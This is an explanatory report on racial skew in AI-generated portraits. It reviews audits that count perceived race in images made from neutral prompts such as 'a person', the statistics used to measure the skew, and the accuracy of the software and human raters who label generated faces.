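# Racial Skew in AI-Generated Portraits

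## What racial skew in generated portraits means

A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written description. When the description is only "a person", the model still has to produce a face with particular skin, hair and features. In many of the systems that researchers have tested, the people and programs that label these faces classify most of them as White, and some other groups seldom or never appear. Racial skew means that one perceived racial category makes up far more than its share of the generated people. The researcher has to state the comparison that defines this share.

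Researchers study racial skew by giving a generator the same short prompt many times, labelling the people in the pictures and counting how many fall under each label. The prompt is neutral, such as "a person, photorealistic", and does not state or hint at a race. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviews 36 papers and uses the term "default generation" for the images produced when a prompt leaves an attribute unspecified.

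The model is only one part of the product that people use. In *Stable Bias*, Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues prefer the term text-to-image "systems", because safety filters and other processing surround the model and outsiders can rarely tell which component produced a given result. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0* system card describes software that can refuse a request before any image is made, and another check on the finished image before the user sees it. In this report, "image generator" means the whole product, and "text-to-image model" means the part that makes the picture.

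### From a prompt to a picture

*Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) divides the usual design of these models into three components. A text encoder turns the prompt into a long list of numbers. A large neural network makes an image guided by those numbers, generally in compressed form to save computation, and a decoder expands the compressed image into pixels.

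The middle component does the work that matters here, and it learns the work by undoing damage. During training, software takes a real image and blends it with random noise, something like the static on an old television. In flow matching, a current recipe that *Rethinking UMM Visual Generation* (2026) sets out compactly, the blend is

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,z$$

where *x* is the training image, *z* is pure noise and *t* runs from 0 (the image intact) to 1 (nothing but noise). The network learns to estimate, for any blend, the direction *z − x* that leads from the image towards the noise.

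To make a new picture, the program starts from a fresh random *z* instead of an image, sets *t* to 1 and follows the learned direction backwards in small steps. It feeds the numbers from the prompt into the network at every step. When *t* reaches 0, the result is the picture.

After a flow matching model draws its starting noise, the rest of the process need not be random. With the same prompt and settings, the same noise produces the same face, and new noise produces a new one. Diffusion models, which are older, use different mathematics and may add a little fresh noise along the way, but both families begin from random noise (*Initialization is Half the Battle*, 2026). Holderrieth and Erives (2025), in *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*, call the two families the state of the art for generating images.

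Some important generators do not use diffusion. OpenAI's DALL-E models do, but the image generator built into GPT-4o in 2025 is autoregressive, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025). An autoregressive model builds its output piece by piece, and each piece depends on the ones before. The model usually picks each piece at random from a set of weighted candidates, so chance affects its output too.

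A prompt gives each possible picture some probability of appearing, and each request draws one picture according to those probabilities. A single White face is very weak evidence of what the probabilities are. Even four in a row are weak evidence, because a generator that drew White people exactly half the time would produce four White faces in about one of every sixteen sets of four. To estimate the probabilities, an auditor has to run the same prompt many times. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, ran each of four neutral prompts 400 times on each of two commercial generators and let the random seed (the number that fixes the starting noise) vary. The result of such an audit is a distribution, the share of pictures in each category, which an ordinary user who asks for one portrait never sees.

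### What "classified as White" means

The race of a person in a generated portrait is perceived race, the category that a viewer or a program assigns to a face from its appearance. Someone in a photograph could be asked about their race, but a generated portrait shows no real person, so perceived race is the only kind that applies. Luccioni and colleagues write that the fictive humans in these pictures "have no inherent gender or ethnicity", although the pictures do have features that viewers read as social markers.

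"Classified as White" means that a person or program had to choose a label for the face from a fixed list and chose White. The label implies nothing about ancestry or self-identification, because the portrait doesn't show a real person. It also doesn't show that the image generator contains a category called "White" and selected it. Nor is the label a measurement of skin tone, which can shift with lighting and make-up. Balestri measures skin tone separately and treats the race labels from his software as consistent proxies, not as ground truth.

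A study's findings depend as much on its list of racial categories as on how it classifies the faces. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) takes seven categories from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 labelled photographs: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. Balestri's results have a single "Asian" category instead. Only the first list makes it possible to find that Southeast Asian people never appear. With either list, a face that many viewers would call mixed has to be assigned to one category or left out of the count. Naik and Nushi acknowledge that race is often continuous and say they use fixed categories for the sake of analysis.

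An audit that sorts generated faces by race runs some risk of "reifying" racial groups. *Measuring Representational Harms in Image Captioning* (2022) counts reifying social groups as a type of harm, and defines it as presenting the link between certain visual traits and a group as natural, when history and culture made it. Luccioni and colleagues avoided giving any face a race label. They generated 2,040 pictures from prompts that named various ethnicities and genders, used software to sort these by visual likeness into 24 clusters, and then looked at which clusters the pictures of different professions fell into. Their results can't be summarized in a figure like "seven in ten were White". Most audits of neutral prompts do use race labels, whose accuracy is a separate problem.

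### Measuring the skew

To judge whether 80 White faces in 100 generated portraits is a skew, a researcher needs a reference distribution, meaning a mix of groups to compare the output with. Smith and colleagues find two main kinds in the literature. One gives every group an equal share, and the other copies real-world proportions, for example from a census or labour statistics.

They also distinguish bias from fairness, which the field often conflates. They use "bias" for a measurement of how the output is distributed and "fairness" for a norm about how it ought to be distributed. A researcher can therefore report how far a generator's output differs from the population of the United States without holding that the two should match. Naik and Nushi compare generated workers with American labour statistics, but warn that a perfect match would not make a model fair, because the real distribution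 is itself biased. In 2024, the choice of reference became a public dispute over Google's Gemini.

Once the reference is fixed, total variation distance (TVD) condenses the comparison into one number. Write *p* for the generator's share of each group and *q* for the share in the reference. Then

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

or, in words, half the sum of the absolute differences. A value of 0 means that the two distributions are identical, and 1 means that they have no group in common. Take an invented case with three groups:

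| Group | Generator | Reference | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The differences add up to 0.60, and half of that is 0.30. This means that thirty of every hundred pictures would have to change from group A to B or C for the output to match the reference. The sum is halved because each change reduces both the surplus in A and the shortfall in B or C.

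If we compare the same pictures with a reference of equal shares, one third for each group, the differences become about 0.47, 0.18 and 0.28, and the TVD rises to 0.47. Because the TVD depends on the reference as well as the images, it is close to meaningless when reported without that reference.

The highest possible TVD also depends on the reference. A generator that drew only group A would score just 0.50 against the reference in the table, because half of that reference is already group A. TVD measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction, so the shares are needed to see which groups are over-represented or under-represented. For example, a generator with shares of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 would also score 0.30 against the table's reference, but with group A under-represented. Small samples also inflate TVD somewhat, since even a generator that matched the reference perfectly would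 almost never produce the exact proportions in fifty pictures.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers who think a mismatch can become a harm usually place it in one of two classes. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds information, an opportunity or a resource from people in a historically marginalised group, as when a program that ranks job applications favours men. Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, credit Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach with bringing the idea of allocative harm into machine learning. A representational harm occurs when the way a system depicts a group, or its failure to depict it, reinforces an unjust social ranking, even if nobody loses a job or a loan.

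Skewed portraits are mainly a representational harm, but they can also lead to material harm. Wan and colleagues mention that police might use an image model to help sketch suspects. A skew in how the model draws criminals could then contribute to a false conviction.

Erasure is a form of representational harm that Shelby and colleagues define as the systematic absence or under-representation of people, attributes or artifacts associated with a social group. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (Liu, Goel and colleagues, 2026), a paper about language systems, adds that anyone claiming erasure must describe a better output in which the group would have been more prominent.

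### The 2023 study and its successors

Naik and Nushi, both then at Microsoft, did an early count of race in images generated from the single word "person". They tested OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and the first version of Stable Diffusion, keeping the first 50 images from each in which software detected a human being. Three paid workers labeled every image, using example faces from the FairFace dataset as a guide. A label stood if at least two workers agreed, and the researchers dropped any image on which all three differed. They also ran FairFace's classifier on the images.

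At least 70% of the people generated by each model, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, were labeled White. DALL-E 2 produced no one labeled East Asian, Southeast Asian or Middle Eastern, and Stable Diffusion produced no one labeled Latino or Middle Eastern. The models were not simply producing the same pictures, since 70% of DALL-E 2's people looked male and 66% of Stable Diffusion's looked female.

A sample of 50 images is better evidence that most faces are White than that a group never appears. If 35 of 50 faces are White, the underlying rate could reasonably lie anywhere between about 56% and 81%, which is a wide range but a majority throughout. A group that made up 2% of a model's output would be missing from a sample of 50 more than a third of the time by chance, compared with about three times in ten thousand for a sample of 400. Groups that did not appear in the 2023 figures are therefore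 best read as rare, and possibly absent from the model's output. The two models also received slightly different prompts, "a portrait of a person" for DALL-E 2 and "a photo of a person" for Stable Diffusion, because Naik and Nushi found that each gave better pictures that way, so small differences between the models deserve little weight.

Both models are now outdated, and researchers have since tested much newer systems. Balestri tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 in the versions available on 28 January 2026. OpenAI published its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) on 8 September of the same year. Because the products keep changing, an audit always describes a particular version on a given date.

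Such counts don't show why one group dominates when race isn't specified in the prompt, or how this affects the people who see the portraits and those who are missing from them.

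## What generators draw when asked only for a person: two audits from 2026

Two audits from 2026 tried neutral prompts on newer systems and collected far more pictures than the 2023 study's 50 per model. Balestri tested two commercial image generators. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested eight models that anyone can download and run. The results appear to disagree, since software labelled 96% of the people in the first audit White, but only 49% of the people in the second audit's neutral portraits.

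### Two commercial generators

Balestri used four prompts: "a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by the word "photorealistic" to discourage cartoons and drawings. He chose these phrases because people commonly treat them as interchangeable. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5 each produced 1,600 pictures, 400 per prompt. He sent the prompts through Google's and Microsoft's developer interfaces, left every setting except picture size at its default, and kept every picture. DeepFace, an open-source program for analysing faces, detected a face in every picture and assigned each one a race, a gender and an age.

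| Race label | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1,535 (95.9%) | 1,550 (96.9%) |
| Latino or Hispanic | 42 (2.6%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Middle Eastern | 23 (1.4%) | 0 |
| Black | 0 | 38 (2.4%) |
| Asian | 0 | 6 (0.4%) |

Balestri doesn't compare these counts with a reference distribution, but the shares are so lopsided that the choice of reference hardly matters. White people make up far less than 96% of the population of either the world or the United States. Measured against equal shares for the five categories, the total variation distance would be 0.76 for Gemini and 0.77 for GPT, out of a maximum of 0.80.

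The two generators differ mainly in the few people they drew who were not White. Gemini's were Latino or Middle Eastern, while three quarters of GPT's were Black. A chi-square test, which measures how far two sets of counts diverge, gives a value of 94 for the two generators, and Balestri reports the difference as statistically significant. Nearly all of that value comes from the four small categories, and the White row contributes less than 0.1 of it.

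### What a count of zero proves

None of Gemini's 1,600 pictures showed a person labelled Black, so it probably produces such pictures very rarely, if at all.

Suppose that a share *p* of Gemini's pictures for these prompts would get the label "Black", and that each picture is an independent draw. The chance of seeing none in 1,600 is then

$$(1-p)^{1600}$$

If *p* were 1%, this chance would be about one in ten million, so we can dismiss 1%. If *p* were 0.1%, the chance would be about one in five, so a share that small could easily have gone unseen. By convention, statisticians reject values of *p* that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, which here means values above about 0.19%, or one picture in 530. Dividing 3 by the number of pictures gives nearly the same cut-off.

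The same upper limit applies to Asian people in Gemini's pictures and Middle Eastern people in GPT's. For a group that appeared in none of the 2023 study's 50 pictures, the limit would be about 6%.

The 0.19% upper limit applies to the average across four prompts. Each prompt, such as "someone", has only 400 pictures, which raises the limit for a single prompt to about 0.75%. Both limits are based on DeepFace's labels, so if it mislabeled some Black or Asian people as members of another group, the share a human viewer would see could be a little higher.

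GPT's 38 Black faces imply an underlying share between about 1.7% and 3.2%. That range is well above the upper bound for Gemini, so the two products do differ. With these prompts, a user would need about 29 pictures from GPT to have an even chance of seeing a Black person, and at least 370 from Gemini.

### The wording changed the gender but not the race

The percentage of people whom DeepFace labelled as men varied among the four phrases, as the table shows.

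| Prompt (each with "photorealistic") | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| a human being | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| an individual | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| a person | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| someone | 27.5% | 0.5% |

GPT drew almost only men for "a human being" and mostly women for "someone". Gemini drew mostly women whatever the wording. Pooling the two generators gives 61.5% women, which looks like a mild imbalance but doesn't describe either one.

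Race did not vary in this way. Balestri states that the racial pattern was stable across the four prompts. He gives no race counts for each prompt, but the totals show that he must be roughly right. Gemini drew only 65 people who were not labelled White. Even if all 65 had come from one prompt, 84% of that prompt's pictures would still have shown a White person. For GPT, which drew 50 such people, the lowest possible figure is 87.5%.

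From this stability Balestri infers that the skew reflects "model-level priors" and not cues in particular words. A model-level prior is the mix of groups that a system produces by default, whichever neutral prompt it gets. The gender results make this inference stronger than it would be alone. If nothing had changed between prompts, one could suspect that the generators treated the four phrases as the same input. GPT plainly did not, and its race labels stayed put anyway. (The people did not all look alike, either: measured skin tone in Gemini's pictures shifted with the wording even though the race labels hardly moved.)

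Still, four near-synonyms in English are a narrow test. The racial mix of the portraits could stay the same between "person" and "someone" but change considerably when the prompt mentions a job or a country. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) examines that possibility. The term "model-level" is also more specific than the evidence supports, because Balestri tested whole products, which may alter a prompt before the image model receives it.

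He also guesses that Gemini's surplus of women may come from developers overcorrecting for a male bias in the training data, and that GPT's surplus of men may come from staying closer to raw internet images. The guess is reasonable, but the audit doesn't test it.

### Eight open models

Wei and colleagues ran all eight models on their own servers, which avoided the problem of hidden company software. Four come from Western developers: FLUX-schnell from the German company Black Forest Labs, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from Stability AI, SANA 1.5 from NVIDIA, and Proteus V0.3 from a member of the Hugging Face community. The other four are Chinese: Hunyuan-DiT from Tencent, Qwen-Image from Alibaba, Kolors from Kuaishou, and Wan2.1, which is mainly a video generator.

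Each model made 1,000 portraits from the prompt "A photorealistic portrait of a person, front-facing." The researchers replaced the few pictures without a usable face, at most 1.8% for any model. (Most of the study's 56,000 pictures come from prompts that add an emotion, such as "angry".)

Wei and colleagues labeled the faces with FairFace's classifier, using four racial categories: White, Black, Asian and Others. "Asian" means East or Southeast Asian. "Others" combines Indian, Latino and Middle Eastern people, whom neither the software nor human raters could reliably tell apart in the generated pictures.

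The reference distribution is the racial makeup of the world's population in 2024. Nobody publishes worldwide statistics on race, so the researchers estimated it by assigning each country's population to a category, for example counting the people of sub-Saharan African countries as Black. They used national statistics to divide mixed populations, such as that of the United States, among the categories. Because the estimate is rough, a difference of a few hundredths between two models is not meaningful, though a large distance from the reference is.

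The table shows each model's distance from that reference, along with two results about combinations of age, gender and race.

| Model | Origin | Race TVD from world population | Near-empty combinations (of 24) | Young Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proteus V0.3 | Western | 0.81 | 20 | 0% |
| Kolors | Chinese | 0.74 | 18 | 0% |
| SANA 1.5 | Western | 0.72 | 20 | 0% |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Chinese | 0.64 | 18 | 0% |
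| Wan2.1 | Chinese | 0.39 | 15 | 6.4% |
| FLUX-schnell | Western | 0.24 | 11 | 1.9% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Western | 0.23 | 17 | 0.6% |
| Qwen-Image | Chinese | 0.23 | 13 | 1.7% |

The three models at the top of the table drew White people in more than 80% of their portraits, and in some cases more than 90%. Hunyuan also scores high, because about 90% of the people it drew were Asian. The distances of 0.23 and 0.24 at the bottom are far smaller but still real mismatches. The share of Black people ranged from zero to about 20% across the eight models.

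Together, the eight models' portraits were 49% White, 26% Asian, 17% Others and 8% Black. Proteus, Kolors and SANA each drew more than 800 White faces, so they account for at least 2,400 of the 3,923 in total. That leaves at most about 1,500 among the other five models' 5,000 portraits, or roughly 30%. Only these three models produced overwhelmingly White portraits, though most of the eight drew White people more often than their share of the world's population.

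It isn't clear why some models are less skewed than others. Wei and colleagues note that several of the models went through alignment training (further training to make a model's output fit people's preferences) or include filters meant to balance demographics, and that these could hide a stronger skew. The study doesn't measure the effect of either. It ran Qwen-Image with a small add-on trained for facial detail, so that result may not hold for the model alone.

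The models again skewed in different directions on gender. The TVD converts directly into a share here because there are only two categories and the reference is close to half and half. Proteus drew about 97% men and SANA about 95% women, although the two would look similar in a table of race labels. Kolors and Wan2.1 came close to parity. More than 60% of SANA's portraits showed White girls or young women whose age the software estimated at 10 to 19.

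### Combinations that almost never appear

An audit that counts race and gender separately can fail to detect that a group is missing. A generator might draw equal numbers of men and women, and a fair share of Black people, while every Black person it draws is a man. Wei and colleagues connect this to the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's discussion of *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors*, a 1976 case that Black women brought against their employer. The court would consider discrimination by race or by sex, but not a combination of the two.

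The researchers therefore sorted the portraits by three attributes at once. Three age groups (under 40, 40 to 59, and 60 or over), two genders and four races make 24 combinations. If all were equally common, each would contain about 42 of a model's 1,000 portraits. They called a combination near-empty if it contained fewer than 10 portraits. The models averaged 16.5 near-empty combinations, ranging from 11 in FLUX to 20 in Proteus and SANA.

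Age explains more of this result than race does. About 92% of the people in the neutral portraits looked under 40, so the middle-aged and old combinations, 16 of the 24, made up only the remaining 8%. If a generator had exactly this age mix but drew every race and both genders in equal numbers, each middle-aged combination would get about 0.9% of its portraits and each old one less than 0.1%, so all 16 would count as near-empty. The age skew alone would therefore produce a figure very close to the observed average.

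Skew by race and gender is visible in the models with more near-empty combinations. Proteus and SANA each left 20 combinations near-empty, and these must include at least four of the eight *young* combinations.

The software placed only 41 of 8,000 people in the oldest age group. By subtraction, 19 of these were White men. None were Black women, and White women over 60 appeared twice. Wei and colleagues listed the eight rarest combinations of age, race and gender. Seven were of old people, and the eighth was of middle-aged Black women. They conclude that age matters more than race or gender among the rarest groups, which include both genders and several races.

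The combination discussed at most length is young Black women, who were much rarer than the reference predicts, though not among the rarest combinations. Multiplying the world's shares of young people, women and Black people gives an expected 5.27%. The models averaged 1.3%, about a quarter of that. The multiplication assumes that the three attributes are unrelated, but African populations are younger than the world average, so the true share of young Black women is probably above 5.27% and the shortfall a little larger than these figures suggest.

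Wan2.1 raises the average share of young Black women because it drew 64 of the 106 in the whole set. They appeared in 6.4% of its portraits, which is more than the expected share. The average for the other seven models is 0.6%, and four of them drew no young Black women.

The general scarcity of Black people explains only part of this. The classifier labelled 641 of the 8,000 people Black, and the published shares imply that 532 of them, or 83%, were men. Of all the portraits, 58% showed men. Part of the gap arises because some models, including Stable Diffusion 3.5 (about 83% men) and Qwen-Image (about 87%), drew mostly men of every race. Counting race separately from gender would not have shown that so few of the Black people these models drew were women.

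Wei and colleagues think labelling errors are unlikely to have produced the shortfall, because the software would have to make mistakes about race, gender and age that all happened to remove the same group.

### Western and Chinese models

Of the four Chinese models, only Hunyuan produced output that resembles China's population. 90% of the people it drew were Asian, and about 91% of people in China are Han Chinese. The other three drew a much smaller share of Asian people. Kolors, made by a company in Beijing, drew one of the highest shares of White people among the eight models.

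Wei and colleagues averaged the race TVDs of the four Western models and the four Chinese models, and got 0.50 for both groups. They then went through all 70 ways of dividing the eight models into two groups of four, counting how often the averages differed by at least as much as they did between the Western and Chinese groups. Since that difference was zero, every division counted, and they found no sign that origin matters.

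This comparison is limited because each side has only four models, so one unusual model can change the result for a whole country. TVD also ignores direction, so Hunyuan's surplus of Asian faces counts the same way as SANA's surplus of White ones. The most common combination among the Western models was young White men, at 26.5%, with young White women just behind. Among the Chinese models it was young Asian women, at 23.2%, and most of those must have come from Hunyuan.

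The data clearly show that models from the same country can differ widely, so knowing which model made a portrait is much more informative than knowing the model's country. The researchers compared pairs of models over all 24 combinations using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. Among Western models, FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 were only 0.12 apart, while Proteus and SANA were 0.54 apart. Hunyuan and Kolors, both Chinese, were 0.60 apart.

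The size of the racial skew again depends on the reference population. The Western models' surplus of White people shrank when Wei and colleagues compared their output with the populations of the United States and Europe instead of the world. Three of the four Chinese models produced far too few Asian people relative to China's population. A developer with a mostly White market could defend mostly White output as matching that market, but the makers of Kolors can't. The surplus of young adults persisted with every reference population.

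### Asking in Chinese

All the prompts so far were in English, and an English prompt might itself suggest a Western person. Wei and colleagues tested this by translating the neutral prompt into Chinese and giving it to only the four Chinese models, because the Western models don't accept Chinese input.

The translation changed the racial mix only modestly, and White people remained over-represented. The paper gives two accounts of the change that are hard to reconcile. In the main text, the researchers report that the White share rose in Hunyuan, Qwen-Image and Wan2.1, which they call counter-intuitive. In the supplement, they report a slight increase in the Asian share for the same three models. Both can be true if the shares of other groups fell, but the researchers don't say whether they did. In both accounts, only Hunyuan's output was close to the population of China, and it was already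 close before the translation.

Wei and colleagues take this as evidence that the racial default lies in the models and not in the language of the prompt. It does count against the simplest explanation, that English words alone produce White faces. But a model that handles both languages may have learned to treat the English and Chinese words for "person" as nearly the same input. A default learned from English captions would then carry over to Chinese prompts, and the test could not detect it.

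The translation's one very large effect was on the gender of the people Kolors drew. About half were women when the prompt was in English, but almost none were when it was in Chinese. The other three models showed no similar change. The researchers suggest that the part of Kolors that processes Chinese text represents an unspecified person as male. This is the second case, after GPT's swing between "a human being" and "someone", in which a seemingly harmless change of wording reversed or erased one attribute. An audit in English alone would have recorded Kolors as one of the most balanced models for gender.

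*Generative AI So White* (2026), a study in the journal *Science Communication*, also compares models from the United States and China. But it uses images of people in various occupations, and an occupation in the prompt can by itself shift the racial mix, so the study addresses a different question from the two audits of neutral prompts.

### Why one audit found 96% and the other 49%

The choice of models could explain the whole gap. Wei and colleagues used the same prompt, classifier and categories for all eight models, yet the White share ranged from at most about 10% in Hunyuan to more than 80% in three others. Their 49% average therefore depends on which models they included, and dropping Hunyuan alone would raise it to about 55%. If they had tested only Proteus, Kolors and SANA, their results would not appear to conflict with Balestri's.

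The audits also used different prompts and classifiers. A request for a front-facing portrait may produce a different sort of picture from "someone, photorealistic". One audit used DeepFace and the other FairFace, which Wei and colleagues found to be more accurate on generated faces. Because the audits have no model in common, there is no way to tell how much of the gap comes from the prompts or the classifiers. Errors by DeepFace could plausibly move a figure of 96% by some points, but they seem less likely to make a balanced set of 1,600 pictures appear to contain no Black or Asian people.

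Both audits treat White as a separate category, so the category lists affect the White share less than they affect the results for other groups. Balestri reports no figure for Indian people, and Wei and colleagues count them under Others. Neither audit therefore shows how often a generator asked for "a person" draws someone who looks Indian, although India has more people than any other country.

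The surplus of young adults is the most consistent result in the two audits. DeepFace estimated an average age of 26.5 for Gemini and 31.7 for GPT, with few children or old people, and all eight open models drew too many people under 40. Both commercial generators and most of the open models also drew too many White people, but the size of that surplus varied greatly, and Hunyuan defaulted strongly to a race other than White.

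## How software and people assign a race to a generated face

Balestri's figure of 96% White comes from labels assigned by DeepFace, and he reports no comparison of those labels with human judgement. To judge how reliable the figure is, we need to know how programs like DeepFace choose a label and how often another program or a person would choose a different one.

### From a picture to a count

An audit starts with a face detector, a program that draws a box around each face in a picture. Balestri's detector found a face in every picture, and he kept only the largest one in each. Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, changed detectors because the ones they tried first missed many faces in portraits by Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The replacement still found no face in 4.4% of that model's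 pictures. If a detector misses one group more often than others, the audit loses more of that group's faces before anyone assigns a race to them.

Next, the software cuts out the box, usually with a small margin, and may rotate the face upright. A neural network then gives the cropped image a score for each category on a fixed list. The scores normally add up to 1.

The software labels each face with the race that scores highest. A face that scores 0.41 for White, 0.38 for Latino and 0.21 for Middle Eastern is counted as White, just like a face that scores 0.99 for White. If a generator produced only faces like the first, the software would count 100% of them as White.

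The list of categories can also force a label that wasn't the program's best guess. FairFace's classifier has a Middle Eastern category, but Onoda and colleagues used five groups that did not include it, so they dropped that score and rescaled the rest. A face that scored 0.50 for Middle Eastern, 0.30 for White and 0.20 for Latino would then score 0.60 for White and be counted as White.

### The programs and their error rates

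FairFace's classifier is a network trained on the FairFace photographs to assign race. DeepFace's race and gender models use an older network design. OpenAI's CLIP measures how well a text fits an image. It has no built-in racial categories, so the researcher writes a description for each group, and the face gets the label whose description fits best. The result depends partly on the researcher's wording.

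Researchers can ask a general vision-language model, which takes pictures and text and answers in text, to classify a face by race. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, from the University of Virginia, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to assign each picture to exactly one of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. Onoda and colleagues used a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL, and asked a separate yes-or-no question about each group.

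Testing any of these classifiers requires faces whose correct label is known, and a generated face has none. In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), Sambandham and Schön used the race named in the prompt as the correct label. They asked two generators for groups such as three Black women, cut out 1,832 faces and checked whether each classifier's label matched the prompt. They had run a similar test in *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026), using single portraits and two more racial groups, Latino and Middle Eastern. Onoda and colleagues instead used 2,500 photographs of real people, 500 from each of five groups.

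| Test | Faces | Groups | FairFace | CLIP | DeepFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sambandham and Schön, group scenes | generated | 4 | 95.7% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Sambandham and Schön, portraits | generated | 6 | 92.8% | 84.8% | 88.4% |
| Onoda and colleagues | real | 5 | 80.5% | 76.7% | not tested |

The four groups in the top row are White, Black, Asian and Indian, which are easier to classify. Sambandham and Schön left out Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces because FairFace often labelled them Indian. CLIP scores about ten points lower with six groups than with four, which puts it behind DeepFace, but the tests also used different pictures.

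Treating the prompt as the correct label probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy. A generator prompted for a Black woman tends to produce a face that fits a conventional idea of one, and such faces are easier to label than faces generated from prompts that don't mention race. The method can also understate accuracy when the generator doesn't produce what the prompt specified. Real photographs are harder to classify. FairFace's 80.5% accuracy excludes photographs in which the detector found no face, and counting those as errors lowers it to 75.5%. The test photographs came from the same collection as FairFace's training images, which should have improved its accuracy.

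On the real photographs, CLIP also mistook many White people for Latino people, labelling 212 of the 500 Latino and only 258 White. An audit that relied on CLIP could therefore miss nearly half of the White faces and understate a White majority. Onoda and colleagues decline to draw conclusions from CLIP's White or Latino counts alone.

### How far people agree

Human raters are the obvious check on the software, but they also disagree with one another. Researchers usually report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the matches that two raters would get by luck:

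$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of faces to which both raters gave the same label, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would match if each assigned labels at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If four groups are equally common, chance gives 25% agreement, so two raters who agree on 84 faces in 100 have a kappa of 0.59 / 0.75, or about 0.79.

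Two members of the Virginia team labelled 300 randomly chosen pictures. The kappa between them was 0.786, and the average kappa between each of them and Gemini was 0.715, so Gemini disagreed with the two people slightly more than they disagreed with each other. With four equally common groups, those values would correspond to agreement on about 84 and 79 faces in 100, but this is only a rough conversion because the real groups were not equally common.

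Disagreement was concentrated in the Hispanic category, for which the team reports a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.463. Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters, so this figure isn't strictly comparable with the other two. In 59% of the disagreements about Hispanic faces the other label was White, and in 33% it was Asian. Gemini tended to label faces Hispanic when the people labeled them White, the same direction as CLIP's error on the real photographs. The two people also often disagreed with each other about this category.

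Wei and colleagues had the same problem. They had planned to use five racial categories, but FairFace performed much worse on Latino and Indian faces than on the rest in a standard set of real photographs, so they used four, including a broad category called "Others". With four categories, FairFace was right about 90% of the time. They later asked 19 people to label faces. The raters identified White, Black and Asian faces correctly 89% to 97% of the time but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues conclude that these groups are hard to tell apart by sight alone, whichever classifier is used. That seems right, since people and several unrelated programs all have trouble with the same groups.

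When most faces in a set are assigned to one race, kappa can be low even though raters agree on nearly all of them. For example, if two raters each call 96 of 100 faces White and agree on 96 faces, their kappa is only 0.48, because they would agree on about 92 by chance.

This quirk probably explains part of the gap between two sets of results. Sambandham and Schön found kappas of 0.85 to 1.00 between pairs of classifiers on faces generated from prompts that named a race. Onoda and colleagues compared FairFace, CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL on pictures from prompts that named an occupation but no race, and found kappas of 0.37 to 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Their list of categories also included Latino, which made the task harder. Across the original model and a version they had retrained, all three programs agreed on 53% to 80% of the faces that FairFace labelled White, Black or Asian, but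 on only 14% to 26% of those it labelled Indian or Latino.

This disagreement also affects the measured skew. Onoda and colleagues report a balance score that converts directly into total variation distance from equal shares. For the same set of pictures, the distance is 0.40 with FairFace, 0.46 with CLIP and 0.57 with Qwen2.5-VL. The skew is large with all three programs, but an auditor who used Qwen2.5-VL instead of FairFace would report a figure about 40% higher.

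### Could mislabelling create the White majority?

Let *w* be the true share of White faces, meaning the share that human viewers would call White. Let *s* be the share of those faces that the software labels White, and *f* the share of all other faces that it wrongly labels White. The observed share is then

$$o = ws + (1-w)f$$

In Balestri's audit, *o* was 96.4% for the two generators together. If the true share were 60% and DeepFace labelled 98% of White faces correctly, those faces would contribute 58.8 points to the observed figure. The other 37.6 points would have to come from the 40% of faces that were not White, so DeepFace would have had to label 94% of them White.

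The same calculation with other assumed shares gives the following.

| True White share | Non-White faces that DeepFace must have labelled White |
|---|---|
| 60% | 94% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 90% | 82% |
| 95% | 66% |

The rates in the tests were all much lower than these. In the portrait test with six groups, DeepFace misclassified about 12% of all faces. Even if every error had been labeling a non-White person as White, that would be only about 14% of the non-White faces.

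We can also rearrange the equation to estimate the true share:

$$w = \frac{o - f}{s - f}$$

If DeepFace labelled 98% of White faces (*s*) and 14% of other faces (*f*) as White, the true White share would be 98%. This is slightly above the observed share because the number of White faces it missed would exceed the number of other faces it labelled White. Under the much harsher assumption that it labelled every White face correctly and half of all other faces as White, the true share would still be about 93%.

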